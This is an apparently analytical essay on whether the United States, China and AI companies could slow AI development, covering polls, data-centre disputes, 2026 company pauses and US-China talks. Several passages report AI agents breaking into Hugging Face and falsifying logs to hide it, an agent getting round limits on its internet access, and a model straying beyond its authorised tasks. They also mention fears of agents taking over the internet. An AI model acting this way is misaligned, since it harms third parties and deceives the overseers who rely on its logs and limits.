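People can oppose a local data centre without wanting AI to slow down. In The Conversation's survey, 65 per cent of respondents opposed building one in their community, including 52 per cent of Republicans. When asked why, only 13 per cent expressed distrust of AI or the companies behind it, while more than twice as many mentioned the environment.

Respondents to polls about AI itself are also cautious. The Future of Life Institute, which favours a ban, polled 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025, and 64 per cent said superintelligence should not be developed until it is demonstrably safe and controllable, or should never be developed. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from May 2023, 61 per cent thought AI posed risks to humanity. Roussel and colleagues say this corroborates the Institute's result, but someone can think AI poses risks and still oppose a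 ban. Roussel and colleagues also report that about 60 per cent supported a six-month pause in 2023, which is a much smaller request than a ban.

Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with competition with China, surveyed 3,128 American adults in April and May 2025. About four in five said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. 80 per cent wanted the government to keep rules for safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9 per cent preferred speed even if that meant fewer rules. At least three in five therefore wanted both the lead and the rules.

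In June 2024 the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, asked American voters to choose between "moving forward on AI as fast as possible", so that the United States would be the first country with extremely powerful AI, and "taking a careful controlled approach" that kept dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries. About three quarters of both Democrats and Republicans chose the careful approach. The mention of terrorists makes the result weaker evidence than it seems, because it presents caution as a way of protecting the country from its enemies. Voters might have answered very differently if the question had mentioned the United States falling behind China.

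None of these questions distinguishes a slowdown that China joins from one that it doesn't, which is the difference that matters in an assurance game. The polls show that a president has political room to negotiate a slowdown, but they provide little evidence that the public would accept one if Beijing refused to take part.

### What Chinese people think

International surveys find much more enthusiasm for AI in China than in the United States. In a 2024 Ipsos poll, 83 per cent of Chinese respondents said AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 per cent of Americans. Ipsos recruits respondents online and warns that those in China are more urban, educated and affluent than the general population. They may also be the people who gain most from AI.

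Evidence about how fast people want AI to develop is more limited. In April 2023 the Beijing researcher Zeng Yi and his colleagues asked several hundred people in China about the American open letter calling for a six-month pause. Roughly a quarter supported pausing systems more powerful than GPT-4, but over 90 per cent wanted a safety and ethics framework for large models that serve the public. The survey did not use a random sample, so we can't generalize these figures to the whole country.

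Chinese respondents may also hide their views when the state has taken a position. In a 2024 study, Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick tested this by asking people how many statements on a list they agreed with, but not which ones. Support for the Communist Party was around 90 per cent when they asked directly, but between 50 and 70 per cent when they used the list. AI is a less dangerous subject than the party, but the government has made it a national priority, so ordinary surveys could overstate support for the race, though nobody appears to have tested by how much.

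Chinese people can't vote against a data centre, though local protests sometimes halt unpopular projects. In 2016 the city of Lianyungang suspended plans for a nuclear fuel plant after several days of street protests. Since 2022 the government has steered data centres towards inland provinces with more land and spare electricity, which probably gives residents less reason to protest.

### Slower, or somewhere else?

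International Business Times reports a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term moratoria could affect about 45 per cent of planned growth in American data-centre capacity. If capacity would otherwise have doubled in a year, and moratoria delayed 45 per cent of the addition, capacity would grow by 55 per cent and the industry would be between four and five months behind schedule. If developers found other sites for half of the delayed projects, the delay would be about two months.

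Many data centres that are refused in one place could probably be built elsewhere. Business Today's *'Tremendous tax'* reports that Trump said in November that companies refused in Texas or California would go to West Virginia. Others could go abroad unless Trump carries out his threat. TechRadar's *'We're going to keep it all in this country'* mentions a $15 billion Google plan for Finland and proposals by Meta and Anthropic to build in Canada. Elon Musk responded to Hinojosa's victory by saying that data centres in space looked attractive, but nobody has yet built a large one there.

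Companies can also pay to overcome some of the objections. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that a gigawatt of AI capacity costs $50 billion to $60 billion. A gas-fired power station of the same size might cost $2.5 billion, so a project that built its own would cost about 5 per cent more. Getting the turbines is a bigger obstacle than their cost, because manufacturers have orders for years ahead. Money is also less likely to persuade people who object to losing farmland or water.

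The delays would probably restrict the everyday use of AI before they slowed the development of new models. A company short of computing power can raise prices or limit its customers' use, and keep its best chips for training. If companies do this, local opposition would reduce their revenue before it slowed the most advanced research. The damage to investors' confidence could then matter more than the delayed construction itself.

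These disputes do not constrain China. A few months' delay in the United States might narrow the gap between the two countries, but Beijing would have no reason to see the delay as a gesture of restraint, since the White House opposes it. Elected representatives are not necessarily trying to slow AI either. On 19 November the Senate passed a bipartisan bill that would make data centres pay for their energy and grid upgrades while speeding up permits for power plants and transmission lines. If the House agrees, the bill will address the complaint about electricity bills and make it easier to build.

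## What governments and AI companies did about pace in 2025 and 2026

Texas imposed its delays on the AI companies, but in 2026 some companies also voluntarily slowed parts of their work, usually for a few weeks. The American and Chinese governments began to discuss how to handle AI accidents, but neither agreed to limit how fast it develops the technology.

### From a promise to pause to real pauses

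In February 2026 Anthropic weakened the promise in its safety policy to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. If every AI company adopted the same rule, at most one would have to pause at any time, and in a close race none would.

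That July, nearly 700 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents ran on OpenAI's models and were taking part in a safety exercise, and they falsified logs to hide their activity, according to a Reuters report cited by the American broadcaster VOA.

OpenAI and Anthropic then paused some of their work. Much of the paused work was reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describe the summer pauses, and the Associated Press reported the one in September.

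| Company | What it stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | External cybersecurity tests and riskier reinforcement learning | Several weeks |
| OpenAI | Training, testing and running its most capable models with access to tools | From late September, with no end date |

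The September pause followed further incidents, including one in which an agent in training got round limits on its internet access. OpenAI said it would resume training only when confident it had added enough safeguards. According to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters, it also shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised tasks in internal tests.

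These pauses resemble a carmaker stopping a production line to fix a fault. They show that a company can halt dangerous work for a few weeks without an agreement with its rivals. They are weaker evidence about restraint in a race, because a company with a faulty product may have to stop regardless of what its rivals do.

### An appeal to slow down and stay ahead

By mid-September, nearly 1,400 employees of leading AI companies had signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked for "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", meaning the use of AI to build better AI. They wanted the means to slow down, but did not say by how much. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, explain that such tools would let companies show they were keeping their promises, but that the science behind the tools is at an early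 stage.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for an actual slowdown on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argued that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a large group of agents might do. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group could take over the entire internet by hijacking other people's computers. His plan had three steps.

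| Step | What it involves | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Outside experts work inside each company, check that it keeps its safety promises and report incidents | Each company; Anthropic committed itself at once |
| Democratic coordination | Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress | The industry, with legal help from governments |
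| Global coordination | Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones and ways to check compliance | Governments |

A company can take only the first step alone, and that step doesn't slow anything by itself. Amodei said that with pacing, companies would continue training models but take enough time to make them safe, and the evaluators would confirm that they had. Leicht points out that the industry hasn't yet agreed on what counts as "paced" development. It could mean limiting what models can do, for example, or how much computing power a company uses to develop new ones. He also thinks that if one major developer refused to join, the risk would be almost as great as before.

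Amodei wanted to slow down without giving up the American lead. According to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, he urged policymakers not to sell China advanced chips, to crack down on smuggling and to prevent unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. He believed these measures would slow China enough to "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years", as quoted in *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. In May Anthropic had argued that the United States and its allies might be able to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months, and that doing so would also help efforts to discuss safety with Chinese experts.

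A US lead of 12 to 24 months would be too short for the slowdown Amodei had in mind. He hoped to gain an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability. If the United States slowed down alone for that long, a rival could reach those levels at about the same time. A two-week pause would use up only 2 to 4 per cent of the lead.

Critics also questioned whether Anthropic could call for a slowdown impartially. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He doubts that the industry should be left to regulate itself. Anthropic's commercial interest gives rivals a reason to discount Amodei's warnings, even if they are true, because a slowdown that preserves the companies' current ranking benefits the leader.

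### Why both governments refused

On 14 September Trump said that efforts to make his administration slow AI were part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Trump and Amodei both wanted to stop China from catching up, but they disagreed about whether the United States could slow down without losing its lead.

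The Chinese government rejected the appeal the same day. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI. The Global Times, a state newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" full of provisions to contain China. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, told the newspaper that Amodei was contradicting himself by asking for China's cooperation while proposing to restrict its chips and computing power. Liu Shaoshan, a Shenzhen researcher who once worked with Amodei, said technology companies had strong short-term incentives to exaggerate how powerful and dangerous AI was.

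The dispute over distillation had already added to the mistrust. A few days before the essay appeared, three American security agencies had accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American models. China's commerce ministry replied that distillation was common practice and that the United States wanted a monopoly.

The Chinese objections are essentially that American proposals for limits are traps designed to keep China in second place. This is partly justified for Amodei's essay, since he said openly that he wanted to widen the American lead. His proposal also fails Kydd's test for a reassuring gesture, because an expansionist United States would accept a slowdown that preserved its advantage just as readily. But Beijing's own proposals would not slow anyone. Xi has called for an AI governance framework among developing countries and has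 promoted China as a leader in openly shared models, which help whoever is behind.

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) accepts that China will not agree to a deal that keeps it permanently second. He argues that the United States must therefore be ready to threaten to throttle China's AI progress, and to drop that threat in exchange for a mutual slowdown. The plan's weakness is that China could retaliate with export controls of its own. China supplies rare earths used in missiles and drones, and Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told NDTV that American data centres also depend on many Chinese components. Japan did accept a smaller fleet than its rivals in 1922, but it received a ban on new American bases in return.

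### What Trump and Xi agreed

The United States and China held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, before Trump returned to office. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*.

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. The May meeting produced a general framework for a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". The September meeting produced more on AI. The White House announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The "super intelligence" in that title is the Trump administration's name for AI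 in general. Both governments confirmed the channel and said they would speed up work on military crisis communications (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

Neither side said what kind of incident would require a message. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger was an agent breaking into websites in either country. For the channel to work, each government would have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other. Chan expected them to concentrate on accidents that cause serious harm, such as an unintended cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

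In a speech on 10 November, Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods in the next stage for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also reports his warning that the two sides should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. Better testing could lead a company to delay a model that failed, but his proposals would not have required a delay.

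After the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, Bessent described an understanding between Trump and Xi that people would "always be involved" when AI makes a military decision, and that AI would not act on its own in "major military actions". This covers more than the 2024 nuclear agreement, but the evidence for it is weaker. In 2024 the White House published a statement and an official Chinese summary echoed it. In 2026 the details came from Bessent's television interview. Fakti.bg's *Trump and Xi agree on human control over military AI* notes that the interview left it unclear whether the two sides had agreed on a written mechanism. The Chinese state news agency reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

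The words "involved" and "major" are also vague. The American system used against Iran helped select over 1,000 targets in 24 hours. A single officer approving 1,000 targets in that time would have less than a minute and a half for each, and could still claim to have been involved. The understanding doesn't prevent either side from building faster or more capable military AI. On 30 September, a few days after the Washington summit, Pete Hegseth had announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the American military's use of AI and drones.

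American officials kept the understanding separate from the race. Bessent said that it had "nothing to do with competition" and that the United States "must stay ahead" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and said that both leaders wanted moderate safety rules. But he also said that "whoever wins SI wins", and he ruled out any rules that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value".

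Trump says he and Xi will meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). Analysts quoted in AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) expect little beyond an extension of the trade truce, which expires on 10 January.

### A chip rule on the day of the summit

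Export controls can slow a rival without slowing the country that imposes them, so they are a way to compete rather than a form of restraint. American policy on them has changed direction more than once. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule requiring licences for exports of advanced chips worldwide. The Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and later allowed licensed sales to China of the H200, a chip one tier below Nvidia's best.

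On 19 November 2026, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, a new American rule took effect, aimed at Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that they know provides a Chinese company with computing power above a set limit. The limit equals roughly 760 H200s, far too few to train a leading model. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates.

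In *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, Singh cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. If China's capacity would otherwise double every year, US restrictions that removed a quarter of it would set the country back by about five months. The loss will probably be smaller, because some exporters may get licences and Chinese companies may find other suppliers.

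The controls also encourage China to become self-sufficient. Bessent said China was ordering few H200s because it was trying to build its own chips, though he thought it was probably many years behind. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he presented American technological leadership as the best defence against cyberattacks that use Chinese models.

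Beijing could easily have taken the timing as an insult. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that Trump often takes or threatens such action before meeting Xi. But the rule also had domestic causes. The Commerce Department was facing criticism over reports that it had let smugglers take Nvidia chips to China, and Congress was considering tougher laws. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) reports that Trump suggested the commerce secretary might have delayed restrictions on one company to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. If so, the administration had held back in the chip dispute to protect the trade truce.

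The summit went ahead, and China's official account of it did not mention chips. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese foreign ministry official, told Reuters that Beijing regards American pressure as a natural part of the relationship and fulfills its promises in stages, so that it always has something left to withhold. Both governments apparently expect to keep competing while they talk.

### Can anyone slow down alone?

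OpenAI and Anthropic showed in the summer that a company can pause briefly on its own. The argument that nobody can slow down alone is stronger for long pauses. Anthropic's February policy made pausing depend on the company's position relative to its competitors, and Amodei's plan left limits on progress to agreements between companies and governments. American companies may also need the government's permission to agree on such limits, because antitrust law restricts cooperation between competitors.

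The United States and China both refused to slow down, so whether a country could do so alone remains untested. Their refusals show only that both governments thought slowing down was too risky or not worth doing.

### Can the leader afford to?

Amodei has long argued that a lead makes caution possible. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, he said that if the United States and China were neck and neck, it would be rational for both to keep pushing the technology forward unless there was very strong evidence of danger. Anthropic has similarly warned that such a race would erode safety standards, according to The Decoder. The model by Roussel and colleagues only partly supports this view. In it, a leader that is far enough ahead can pause even while the follower races, but a mutual pause is harder to keep when one side has a small lead than when neither is ahead.

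Trump believes that the United States is leading "by a lot", yet his administration has tried to extend the lead instead of using it to slow down. A lead may allow a government to slow down, but it doesn't give it a reason to. Efforts to extend the lead also make a joint slowdown harder to negotiate. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, thinks that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, and each new restriction gives it another reason to suspect that an American offer to slow down together would keep it in second place.

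The summer's pauses fit the claim about leaders better, because the companies that paused were ahead of their Chinese rivals. But the companies stopped only some of their work, mostly for a few weeks. No company or government has tried a pause of a year or more between equals, which would be a much harder test because each side would have to trust the other not to use the time to move ahead.

### Does shared danger bring rivals to the table?

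Events in 2026 fit the idea that shared danger encourages cooperation. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and by late September the two governments had agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents. But they had already held talks in 2024, before any of the 2026 incidents, and in 2026 they also had a trade truce to protect. Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese political scientist, thinks Xi just wanted to keep talking and drag things out.

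Danger may also have led the two countries to agree on accidents because neither loses ground by warning the other about one. A limit on pace would require both to give up something they value. McGuire thinks the modest results in September may be close to the most the relationship can support now.

The two governments don't yet see the danger as shared in the way Root's model requires. Bessent blamed Chinese models for AI-based attacks, although the best-known attack of the year had come from agents built on American ones. In September a senior Chinese security official accused "certain nations" of using their advantage in AI to hold others back. A government that thinks the danger comes from its rival's AI has reason to race as well as to set up a hotline.

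Singer thinks China could drop its refusal to slow down if Chinese companies found evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. Beijing would then have a reason to slow down that didn't depend on trusting Washington.
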